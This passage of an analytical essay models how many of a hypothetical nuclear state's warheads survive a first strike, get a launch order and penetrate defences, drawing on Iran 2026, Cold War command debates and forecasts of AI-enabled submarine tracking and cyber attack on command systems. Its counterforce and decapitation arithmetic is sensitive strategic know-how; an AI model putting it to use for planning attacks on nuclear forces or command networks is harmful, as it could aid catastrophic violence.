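- **Submarines and bombers add almost nothing.** China keeps one of its six missile submarines at sea. CSIS expects American and allied forces to confine them to waters from which they could not reach most of the United States, and China's current bombers cannot reach it at all.

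The assumption about launch timing matters most for the silos, because missiles that China launched on warning would not have to survive the attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* suggests that China takes this option seriously. It expects China to guard against false alarms with better technology and to avoid political or regulatory safeguards that would slow its response. CSIS accepts that a mature launch-on-warning posture would change its conclusion.

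The calculation also depends on how many warheads the attacker can spare. CSIS expects China to have 350 new silos by the 2030s. Aiming two warheads at each would take 700, while Kristensen and Korda's figures imply that American submarines now carry about 970. CSIS says that if the United States had to keep half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, an attack on China would use up too many warheads. It warns that trying to exploit the American advantage would be dangerous.

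A Chinese launcher that survives may not have a warhead, because China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage (Kristensen 2026). The launcher can't be used for nuclear retaliation until someone brings it one, and the storage sites would be obvious targets. In a surprise peacetime attack, the location of the warheads may therefore matter more than the location of the launchers.

The 2035 results are best read as a conditional calculation. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2026) argues that the future of China's arsenal is unclear because China reveals so little about it, and that some American officials' worst-case predictions are not necessarily the most likely. Wu was more optimistic than CSIS about China's prospects. In 2019 he thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. This does not strictly contradict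 CSIS, because Wu considered the deterrent far from assured even at its 2010 level.

Both analyses support a wider point that Li and Wu make about China and the United States. Because the American arsenal is so much larger, changing either side's warhead count by half would not greatly affect what survives in China. Better American intelligence or Chinese concealment would matter much more.

### Evidence from real campaigns

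No country has attacked another's nuclear missiles, so analysts look for evidence in conventional wars. For decades their main example was the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, when American and allied aircraft searched the desert for mobile launchers. In *The Role of Special Operations Forces in Operations Against Theater Missiles*, Riley (1995) reported that post-war analysts could not identify a single Scud destroyed before launch. The same was true of Germany's V-weapons in the Second World War.

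Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argued that analysts had drawn too much comfort from this kind of evidence. They found that the United States had developed substantial capabilities for tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that few people appreciated its successes. They also objected to using the Scud hunt as a guide, because the United States had spent decades studying Soviet forces and a nuclear war would have justified almost any effort to find them.

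This objection weakens the Scud hunt as evidence that mobile missiles are safe, but it doesn't provide a detection probability to use instead. According to a review for ISSF, Long and Green's argument means that poor intelligence is no longer an obstacle to a disarming first strike. That goes further than their main claim, that American intelligence had been much better than most experts believed. An attacker could find far more launchers than experts expected and still miss enough to lose several cities.

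Two campaigns in 2025 gave analysts newer evidence. In one, Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in cargo trucks, after 18 months of planning. According to CSIS, the drones successfully targeted 40 aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers that Russia will struggle to replace. Experts estimated that Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The percentage is so high partly because many Russian bombers were already out of working order.

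Bombers can take off quickly if they have warning, but on the ground they are large, fragile and easy to see. Ukraine's Spider Web operation showed that an attacker may not need missiles, or even an air force, to reach them. Ukraine knew where the bombers were parked, so the operation is much weaker evidence that submarines at sea or launchers hidden in a forest are vulnerable.

The other campaign was Israel's attack on Iran, Operation Rising Lion. Israel had prepared for years and smuggled drones into the country. It claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in later waves. If Israel's figure is right, Iran still had about 240 launchers, so its rate of fire fell by much more than its number of launchers.

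### Iran in 2026

A longer American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 showed how hard it is to count survivors, even for an attacker that controls the sky. In April, after five weeks of bombing, US intelligence believed about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to a CNN report relayed by Kurdistan24. Some of those were buried and possibly out of reach. The Pentagon called the report completely wrong.

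The estimate rose in May. US intelligence now assessed that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles, according to a New York Times story cited in i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by secretaryrofdefenserock, discusses a Washington Post report on a CIA assessment that put the share of launchers at about 75 percent. President Trump gave far lower estimates of the remaining missiles, 18 percent in May and 21 or 22 percent in June, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*.

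| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | What Iran had left |
|---|---|---|
| April | US intelligence | About 50% of launchers |
| May | US intelligence | 70 to 75% of launchers, 70% of missiles |
| May | President Trump | 18% of missiles |
| June | President Trump | 21 to 22% of missiles |
| November | US intelligence | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, more than half the pre-war stock |

Part of the confusion arose because the attackers had sealed the entrances to many underground sites instead of destroying the sites. They were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia. Iran then dug its way back in, and by May it had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities. Digging probably doesn't explain the whole increase from April to May, since the April figure already included some buried launchers. US intelligence had probably also revised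 its view.

Iran's rate of fire in April was a misleading guide to how many launchers it had left. The White House said that missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 percent. American officials estimated that Iran was firing about 20 missiles a day, the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026) reported, while a Western official put the number at 15 to 30. An analyst who assumed that launchers had fallen in proportion to launches would have concluded that only a tenth had survived, but US intelligence thought about half had.

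Prothom Alo's report gives several reasons for the gap. Iran was hiding launchers in bunkers and caves so that it could keep threatening its neighbours if the war dragged on. Damage to its command system made large salvos difficult. Iran also used so many decoys that American officials could not be sure how many real launchers they had hit, and its crews were repairing some bombed bunkers within hours.

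Iran's later attacks fit the higher estimates better. In the week of Trump's June estimate, Iran fired dozens of missiles, and Kuwait said it had intercepted 30. In November, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that Iran had attacked a neighbouring country for the second time in 48 hours. The attacks show that Iran could still fire, but they are weak evidence of the size of its reserve, because a country with only a fifth of its missiles left could have done all of this.

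By November, US intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Even after months of war and surveillance, the upper figure was two-thirds higher than the lower one. Some of those missiles may be new, because another intelligence estimate put Iran's production at about 50 a month. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

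### How far the conventional cases carry over

Some differences would make a nuclear attacker more successful than these campaigns suggest. A nuclear warhead can destroy a truck several kilometres away, so the attacker can be much less precise about the truck's location. A nuclear warhead could also collapse tunnels that conventional bombs only blocked. If Long and Green are right, a major power would also know far more about a nuclear rival's launchers than the United States knew about Iraq's.

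Other differences help the defender. The attacks on Iran lasted for weeks, and the attackers could return to a site whenever a launcher appeared. A disarming nuclear strike has to succeed almost at once, before the survivors can fire. Keeping aircraft circling over a strong opponent would also be hard. CSIS notes that the United States could not count on controlling the air in a war with China.

The biggest difference is the standard of success. The United States and Israel could continue a war in which Iran fired 20 conventional missiles a day, but 20 nuclear missiles would be a catastrophe. Even Trump's lowest estimate for Iran, 18 percent, would leave State B with 43 warheads if applied to its arsenal.

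A nuclear state also needs much less from its surviving launchers than Iran did, because it does not have to keep up a barrage for weeks. A launcher stuck in a blocked tunnel for two days can still fire once its crew digs it out, if someone is left to give the order. Analysts should therefore count blocked launchers separately from destroyed ones, because an attacker that treats them the same will think it is safer than it is.

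### State B's residual force

State B's enemy fires two warheads at each of State B's silos, leaving an average of 2.1 silo-based missiles. The attack also destroys everything in garrison or in port. A dispersed mobile missile has a 70 percent chance of being destroyed, and a submarine at sea has a 20 percent chance.

In peacetime, State B has 20 mobile missiles dispersed and one submarine at sea. On alert it has 50 missiles dispersed and three submarines at sea. The averages are:

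| Part of the force | Warheads outside bases in peacetime | Survivors | Warheads outside bases on alert | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Not applicable | 2.1 | Not applicable | 2.1 |
| Mobile missiles | 20 | 6.0 | 50 | 15.0 |
| Submarines | 16 | 12.8 | 48 | 38.4 |
| **Total** | | **20.9** | | **55.5** |

Of State B's 240 warheads, about 21 survive in peacetime and about 55 on alert. Its silos hold 42 percent of the arsenal but provide only a tenth of the warheads that survive in peacetime. Sending one more submarine to sea in peacetime would add nearly 13 surviving warheads without any new construction. A hundred more silos would add about two, if the enemy could spare another 200 warheads to attack them.

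The 70 percent figure is a severe assumption, and the conventional campaigns suggest lower figures. If the enemy destroyed only a third of the dispersed missiles, as Israel claimed to have done with Iran's launchers in 2025, about 74 warheads would survive on alert. If it destroyed none, as in the Scud hunt, about 90 would. Going from 70 percent to zero changes the number of surviving warheads by a factor of about 1.6. Moving from peacetime to alert changes it by a factor of about 2.7, so in this example State B's alert state matters more than the exact detection probability.

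The averages also obscure how widely the outcomes vary, because submarine warheads survive or are lost 16 at a time. In peacetime, when the average is 21 surviving warheads, the one submarine has an 80 percent chance of surviving, which leaves about 24 warheads in total, and a 20 percent chance of being destroyed, which leaves about eight.

A common-cause failure would be worse. Suppose the 20 percent figure for submarines means a one-in-five chance that the enemy has secretly learned to track all of them. The average number of surviving submarine warheads on alert is still 38.4, but the chance of losing all three submarines rises from 0.8 percent to 20 percent.

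The same can happen on land if, for example, the enemy has broken the code that launcher crews use to report their positions. If the mobile missiles all survive or are all lost together, and the same is true of the submarines, the chance that State B loses every warhead in peacetime is about 1 in 60. If each weapon survived or was lost independently, that chance would be about 1 in 50,000, although the average number of survivors would be the same.

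Going on alert does not reduce the 1-in-60 risk, because an enemy that can track every launcher and submarine will find 50 missiles as surely as 20. State B could reduce the risk by using different codes and hiding methods for different units, so that one breakthrough would not expose them all.

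## From surviving weapons to weapons that arrive

On average, 21 of State B's warheads survive a surprise attack in peacetime, and about 55 survive if the force is on alert. Before any of them can hit the attacker, a surviving leader has to recognise the attack and send the crews an order they can tell is genuine. Then the missiles have to work, and their warheads have to get past any defences.

The attacker can interfere with nearly all of this. A few warheads aimed at a capital and its communications sites might stop more missiles than hundreds of warheads aimed at silos.

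### A formula that assumes the order

US Strategic Command, which would run an American nuclear war, has a standard formula for the chance that a weapon reaches its target. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes it from a 2020 instruction that the command released in response to a freedom of information request. Apart from a small correction for weapons that hit terrain on the way, it is:

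**Probability of arrival = survival before launch × reliability × penetration of defences**

The formula leaves out the chance that crews receive a valid order and carry it out in time. The armed services estimate that chance separately, but the instruction limits its use to spotting problems and trends. In Hayes's example, a missile is 90 percent reliable and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving and acting on an order, so the real chance of success is 76.5 percent.

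The omission may be reasonable for a planner matching missiles to targets, because the plan matters only if someone orders it, but an analyst of retaliation can't assume the order will be given.

Peacetime tests are little help in estimating the missing number. The instruction treats 99 percent connectivity on the radio links to missile silos as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but nobody was attacking the network during that time.

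Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, explained in 1987 why a war would be different. Nuclear explosions would disturb the atmosphere and block radio signals. Relay aircraft would fly in and out of range, and generators would run out of fuel. Some links might fail and then recover, so the chance of getting a message through would depend on when it was sent. According to Hayes, Carter thought any single figure would rest on too many assumptions to mean much. The same is true of the 0.7 used for State B below.

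### The Cold War argument about command

Analysts in the 1980s disagreed about how much an attack on the command system would weaken American retaliation. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that his colleagues had spent too much effort comparing the two sides' weapons. He concluded that the command system was vulnerable enough to rule out effective retaliation and to invite a Soviet first strike.

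Carter was less pessimistic. He held that massive and devastating retaliation was assured, although a surprise attack might make it less coherent. Davis (2019) cites this view in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* and considers it the most credible assessment of the period.

Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as effective. Hitting hundreds of military targets in a planned sequence requires a command network that keeps working, while destroying a dozen cities requires much less. An attacker would still have reason to fear missiles aimed at its cities even if they would arrive out of sequence.

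Evidence that emerged later supports Blair's view that the leadership was vulnerable. Blair (2014) describes declassified studies of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. The studies all concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. But other declassified documents showed that successive presidents had given some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Killing the president would therefore not have removed everyone who could order retaliation.

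*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2024) describes the American system as fundamentally the same as it was in the 1970s. According to U.S. Strategic Command, it consists of more than 204 separate systems. That number probably makes the network harder to destroy, but it also makes its wartime performance harder to predict. Hyten admitted to Congress that he could not really explain why it worked so well.

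Before either side uses a nuclear weapon, non-nuclear attacks could also make a launch order less likely to get through. In 2018 the Carnegie Endowment called the vulnerability of American command and control to such attacks a very real problem, and warned that building separate nuclear and conventional systems would be costly.

### Keeping the order alive

A government can prepare for decapitation by delegating launch authority in advance, as American presidents did. This makes retaliation more likely but also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission. Davis would allow delegation only when forces are on high or extreme alert.

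Britain's arrangements are unusual because they can work even after the government has been destroyed. Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she can name deputies who take over the decision if the prime minister dies. Gower (2019), a former submarine commander who later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that each new prime minister also writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine in case the deputies die too. A commander who suspects that an attack has destroyed the government must go through a long series of checks before opening this "letter of last resort".

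British missiles have no locks that need a code from outside the submarine, because there might be nobody left to send one. A submarine on patrol listens for messages but does not reply, because a transmission could reveal its position. London would therefore be unable to confirm that an order had arrived. The missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire, so British retaliation might come long after the attack.

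Outsiders can't estimate how likely the letters are to order retaliation, because only the sitting prime minister knows what they say. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that in 2026, around the time Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, the Ministry of Defence revealed that it held no documents on the options. Gower argues that the letters deter whatever they say, because an attacker can't rule out an instruction to retaliate. That is plausible, but it depends on whether a leader would have the resolve to give such an order.

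Soviet leaders distrusted delegation, so they instead dug deep command bunkers and built what Blair calls a "dead hand" apparatus that automated retaliation. The system, named Perimeter, entered service in 1985. Its sensors detect the light, radiation, pressure and ground shocks of nuclear explosions. If an attack has destroyed the leadership, Perimeter can send a launch order to the missile forces. It let Soviet leaders keep control in peacetime without making retaliation depend on their survival, but they had to trust the sensors.

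### The strikes on Iran's leaders

The 2026 war was a rare test of what happens when an attacker kills a country's leaders. An air strike on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour of the war, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). The defence minister, the armed forces chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards also died that weekend. The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* (2026) dates their deaths to the first day, while ABP Live's *After Khamenei, Iran's Armed Forces Chief Killed In US-Israel Strikes* describes a separate strike a day later. Semafor's *US, Israel strikes deepen Iran’s leadership succession crisis* (2026) reports President Trump's claim that at least 48 leaders had died.

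Iran still retaliated, firing missiles at Israel and at American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, and kept fighting until the two sides announced a deal in mid-June. Khamenei's son Mojtaba took over as supreme leader.

Iran had prepared for this for about 20 years. The National reports that Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, split the military command into 31 parts that could each fight alone. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said during the war that units were following "general instructions given to them in advance", which is a form of delegation.

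The case is strong evidence that killing a country's leaders does not reliably stop retaliation if the country has planned for their deaths. It also fits Davis's warning about coherence, since damage to Iran's command system made large salvos difficult. But it is weaker evidence about nuclear forces, because governments usually control nuclear weapons much more tightly than conventional missiles. A local commander may have no usable warhead, or may lack the code to unlock one. A nuclear attack would also do far more damage to communications. A state that reserves every launch decision for one person should not assume that its forces would respond as Iran's did.

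### Launching before the attack lands

Launch on warning leaves only about half an hour for sensors to detect the incoming warheads, leaders to believe the warning and decide to retaliate, and the order to reach the crews.

Suppose State B has a 70 percent chance of completing that sequence in time. With the reliability and penetration figures used below, its 100 silos would then deliver an average of about 36 warheads, compared with fewer than one if State B waited. The total from its peacetime force would rise from about 7 to 42. Misjudging State B's launch policy will therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging the hardness of its silos.

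Official policy may be a poor guide to practice. Davis notes that launching under attack was the US operational default during the Cold War, even though policymakers did not intend it to be. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, called the practice "hair trigger and irresponsible".

False alarms were the main reason for concern. On 9 November 1979 the American warning centre reported a large Soviet attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was called at three in the morning and called again with confirmation of the attack. He learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Officials blamed a training tape, but details released in 2012 pointed to a software fault that nobody could reproduce. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and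 waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came.

Even a small annual risk of launching by mistake adds up. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would be about 5 percent. Nobody knows the true annual risk, but a state runs it every year, including years when no enemy intends to attack.

In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) called for the United States to give up launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack. Blair had already proposed in 1985 that the long-term goal should be to delay retaliation by at least 24 hours. Davis also thinks that a response to a surprise attack could reasonably wait for many hours. Waiting would suit a country with submarines at sea and a durable command network. It would be much harder for a country that keeps most of its missiles in silos, because few of them would be left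 a day later.

### A simple model of missile defence

Warheads that survive all of this may still have to get past interceptors. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, treats each attempt to stop a warhead as a matter of chance. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability k, and the defender fires n interceptors at each warhead, then:

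**Chance of destroying a warhead = chance of tracking it × (1 − (1 − k)^n)**

The tracking term covers failures that affect every shot at a warhead, such as mistaking it for a decoy, which more interceptors can't fix. Leakage is the share of warheads that get through. As with State B's silos, the chance of destroying every warhead is the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of the number of warheads.

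Wilkening assumes, for illustration, that a defense has a 99 percent chance of tracking a warhead and that each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying a tracked one. Four interceptors fired at a warhead then have a 98 percent chance of destroying it. At that rate, the defense has an 83 percent chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack of ten, but only a 16 percent chance of stopping all 100 in an attack of 100, even with 400 interceptors.

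The number of interceptors matters too. Suppose that State B's enemy has 100 interceptors and fires up to four at each warhead. The table assumes that State B's order gets through and that 85 percent of its missiles work:

| What State B fires | Warheads facing the defence | Average getting through | Chance that none get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole arsenal, before any attack | 204 | 135 | Practically zero |
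| Alerted force, after a first strike | 47 | 4 | 1% |
| Peacetime force, after a first strike | 18 | 0.3 | 72% |

The enemy's defence would barely protect it from State B's whole arsenal, but would probably stop everything that survived a surprise attack, because it would face fewer warheads. This is why a nuclear state may worry about a defence that could never stop its full force.

The table's assumptions favour the defence, however. If each warhead travelled with two decoys that the defender could not distinguish from it, the average number of warheads getting through would rise from 0.3 to about 2 for the peacetime force and from 4 to about 24 for the alerted one. Interceptors may also perform worse in war than in tests. Designers in the 1990s hoped for kill probabilities of 0.80 to 0.85, but Wilkening reports that the Patriot system apparently achieved between 0.09 and 0.25 in the 1991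 Gulf War, and possibly less. At 0.25, about six of the 18 peacetime warheads would get through even without decoys.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the American plan for a much larger missile defence. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against missile attacks by major powers as well as smaller states. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon has started with a more modest plan to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against a decapitation strike or an attack by a rogue state. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

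Protecting American leaders would mainly help the United States to retaliate. A missile defense covering the whole country would also reduce the number of weapons Russia or China could deliver after an American first strike, so those governments have more reason to worry about whether their surviving weapons would reach their targets.

It is unclear whether the second stage will ever exist. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fully meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Trump has asked for another $18 billion, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to approve it.

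The most ambitious part of the plan is a network of armed satellites, which no country has deployed. In August Guetlein said 12 contractors had passed the first tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and several other companies from parts of the competition because of weak early results. The Congressional Budget Office expects the satellites alone to cost more than $700 billion, and Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with them if they are unaffordable.

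### State B's delivered total

State B's remaining losses depend on three more invented figures. A surviving weapon has a 0.7 chance of receiving a launch order and a 0.85 chance of working, and its warhead has a 0.6 chance of getting past the enemy's defences. State B does not launch on warning.

| Stage | Peacetime | On alert |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads owned | 240 | 240 |
| Survive the first strike | 21 | 55 |
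| Receive an order | 15 | 39 |
| Work as intended | 12 | 33 |
| Get past defences | **7** | **20** |

State B owns 240 warheads but delivers an average of about 7 from its peacetime force and 20 from its alerted force. Using 0.6 for both forces is a simplification, because a defence with a limited stock of interceptors would stop a larger share of the smaller force.

The averages also depend on how one interprets the 0.7. Missile crews and submarines all wait for the same order from the same leaders, so if those leaders are dead or the main transmitters are destroyed, the whole force may fail to launch. If each crew and submarine instead had an independent 70 percent chance of receiving the order, the chance that no warhead arrived would be about 2 percent in peacetime and about 1 in 7,000 on alert.

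Suppose the order reaches either everyone or no one. The averages are still 7 and 20, but the chance of no retaliation is now at least 30 percent. When the order gets through, an average of about 11 warheads arrive from the peacetime force and 28 from the alerted one.

Going on alert barely reduces the 30 percent chance of no retaliation. Adding a hundred missiles would barely reduce it either, because they would depend on the same order. A better command system would help much more. Raising the chance that the order gets through from 70 to 90 percent would add only about two warheads to the peacetime average, but it would cut the chance of no retaliation to 10 percent.

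State B could also copy Britain's letters of last resort. If a surviving submarine had a 50 percent chance of firing without an order, the chance of no retaliation in peacetime would fall from 30 to about 18 percent. It would not fall further because the enemy has a one-in-five chance of destroying the only submarine at sea, and the letter might contain instructions not to fire.

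## How artificial intelligence changes the estimate

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change the four probabilities in State B's estimate that depend on how good the attacker's technology is. Two are the attacker's chances of destroying a dispersed mobile missile and of destroying a submarine at sea. The other two are State B's chances of getting an order to its crews and of getting a warhead past the defences. AI would add little against the silos, because the attacker can already destroy nearly all of them.

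In a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways AI could undermine retaliation. It could help an attacker find and destroy the weapons, disable the command system, or stop the surviving missiles in flight. They think deterrence will probably survive all three. Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, is less confident. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike affordable by the mid-2030s.

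The evidence for AI's effects is much better for some tasks than for others:

| Input | Supported by evidence | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile missiles destroyed | Faster sorting of satellite images | Following every launcher despite decoys and cover |
| Submarines destroyed | Modest gains in processing sonar signals | Tracking a whole fleet at once |
| Orders received | Finding flaws in software | Disabling a nuclear command network |
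| Warheads getting past defences | Help with software and engineering design | Reliable recognition of decoys, and very cheap interceptors |

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. But they warned against taking comfort from this, because a country that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

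### Finding mobile missiles

Winter-Levy describes the search for mobile launchers as a pattern-recognition problem that suits AI well. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training image-recognition software.

Such software would mainly save time. The launcher in the earlier example drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and an explosion within three kilometres would wreck it. Pimpale estimates that a submarine's missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If analysts need 20 minutes to spot the launcher in the images and the missile takes another ten to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in an area 44 times as large as a single warhead would cover. If software cut the 20 minutes to one, the area would shrink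 to six times what a warhead would cover.

The same software would help much less with a missile fired from another continent, because the launcher could keep moving during the missile's half-hour flight. State B could also respond by driving its launchers faster. At 60 kilometres an hour, the six would become 13.

Decoys are a harder problem for software. During the 1991 Scud hunt, aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers. Loss (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that an official American survey later concluded that most and possibly all of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that resembled launchers. Some had radar and infrared signatures that the crews' sensors could not distinguish from those of real launchers. Software can't detect a difference that the sensor didn't record, though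 a better sensor might record it.

Other countermeasures are just as simple. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting, which would hide launchers from some sensors. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites, although its enemy might see that as the start of a war.

AI can also help the defender deceive. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects AI to make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. For example, a defender could use AI to plan the movements of real and fake launchers so that both produce the same pattern of radio traffic and tyre tracks.

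### Checking the claims about submarines

Pimpale proposes finding submarines with two kinds of satellite. One would use radar to look for the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. The other would use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, and could in principle detect a stationary submarine. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, because the satellites would locate them only from time to time.

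The technical literature supports part of the radar claim. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) reports evidence that radar can detect a submarine's effects on the surface in certain conditions, but found no available evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines moving slowly at depth, which is how they normally hide.

Pimpale says that some frequencies of lidar can detect submarines as deep as 200 metres, but that the method needs clear weather. It also needs very clear water. If the sea removed 3 percent of the light per metre, for example, a pulse that travelled 200 metres down and 200 metres back would keep only about five millionths of its strength, even before counting the light that the hull absorbs or scatters. In murkier water that removed 10 percent per metre, practically nothing would return. AI can help pick a weak signal out of noise, but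 it can't reduce the amount of light lost in the water.

Any system that searches a whole ocean also has to deal with false alarms. Stefanick explains that a search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. If a system made a million decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 100,000, it would produce 240 false alarms a day, while State B has three submarines at sea. A less sensitive system would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real submarines.

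Even if the attacker's sensor is perfect, a submarine can move into water that the attacker has already searched. In the standard model of a random search, an attacker that has covered an area as large as the whole patrol zone has a 63 percent chance of having found a given submarine. Covering three times that area raises the chance to 95 percent, but the chance of having found all three submarines is still only about 86 percent.

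Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, looked at the main technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting a signal, could improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. Meanwhile, submarines may be getting harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming was shortening the range of underwater sound detection in most of the areas it studied.

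Better sensors can also protect submarines. China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they can install and repair underwater microphones more easily than a distant enemy can. They could use these microphones to detect American attack submarines and drive them away. Stefanick expects this kind of protection to improve faster than the threat, and thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

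Stefanick bases his forecast partly on the expectation that the United States and its rivals will improve their sensors at a similar pace. Pimpale's scenario assumes that one country is far ahead, so this part of the forecast doesn't fully address it. But the limits on detecting a quiet submarine would still apply, however large the lead.

China is working on an ocean surveillance programme called Transparent Oceans. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles have claimed such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. It also cites two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, who say this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the sounds of the target submarines. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, called his conclusions about the programme tentative because little information is public.

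Cote (2019) emphasises that survivability also depends on whose submarines they are and who is looking for them. AI could make a noisy submarine in a narrow sea much easier to find, but make almost no difference to finding a quiet one in the open Atlantic. An analyst should therefore not raise the detection probability for every country by the same amount.

### Attacking the command system

AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts or aim weapons at early-warning satellites. It would do little against the deepest command bunkers, which are about 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is reaching them rather than finding them.

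Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. AI can already find flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's AI model Mythos as a demonstration. Even so, he doubts that an attacker could simply hack a launch-on-warning system, and expects AI to cause confusion and delay instead.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network. An intruder would therefore have to attack the systems that carry the orders and stay hidden inside them until the day of the war. It couldn't safely test its software on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the beginning of an attack. It would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the intruder's intelligence about a very secret system. The defender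 could also use AI to find and repair the flaws the intruder planned to exploit.

A short delay could still help the attacker. If confusion cut State B's chance of launching its silo-based missiles on warning from 70 to 20 percent, the average number of warheads arriving from those missiles would fall from about 36 to 10. A delay would matter less to a submarine that could wait several days for an order, unless the attacker used the time to find it.

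Goldstein and Salib expect that frightened governments might delegate launch authority more widely or build more automatic systems like Perimeter, perhaps including some that would fire unless someone regularly cancelled the launch. Either change would increase the existing danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

### Improving missile defence

A missile defence could use AI to predict a warhead's path and to tell warheads from decoys. The second ability would be especially useful, because software that recognised every decoy would cancel the benefit State B got from adding two decoys to each warhead. The average number of warheads getting past 100 interceptors would fall from about 24 back to four.

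To learn the difference, the software would need reliable data on State B's decoys, but State B has strong reasons to hide that data. Winter-Levy notes that a country could also alter the behaviour of its missiles during tests to mislead a rival's software. The rival might not discover the mistake until a real attack.

Present defences are too small for better software to make them effective against a major power. In a longer essay on the subject, Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming there were no decoys and each shot succeeded or failed independently.

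A state that lost confidence in its missiles could look for other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel underwater to an enemy's coast. A government could also try to smuggle a weapon into an enemy's country beforehand. Neither method would have to get past interceptors, although either could be discovered.

### Pimpale's argument about cost

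Pimpale lists six things that an attacker would have to do for a disarming strike to succeed:

- prevent the victim from launching on warning
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
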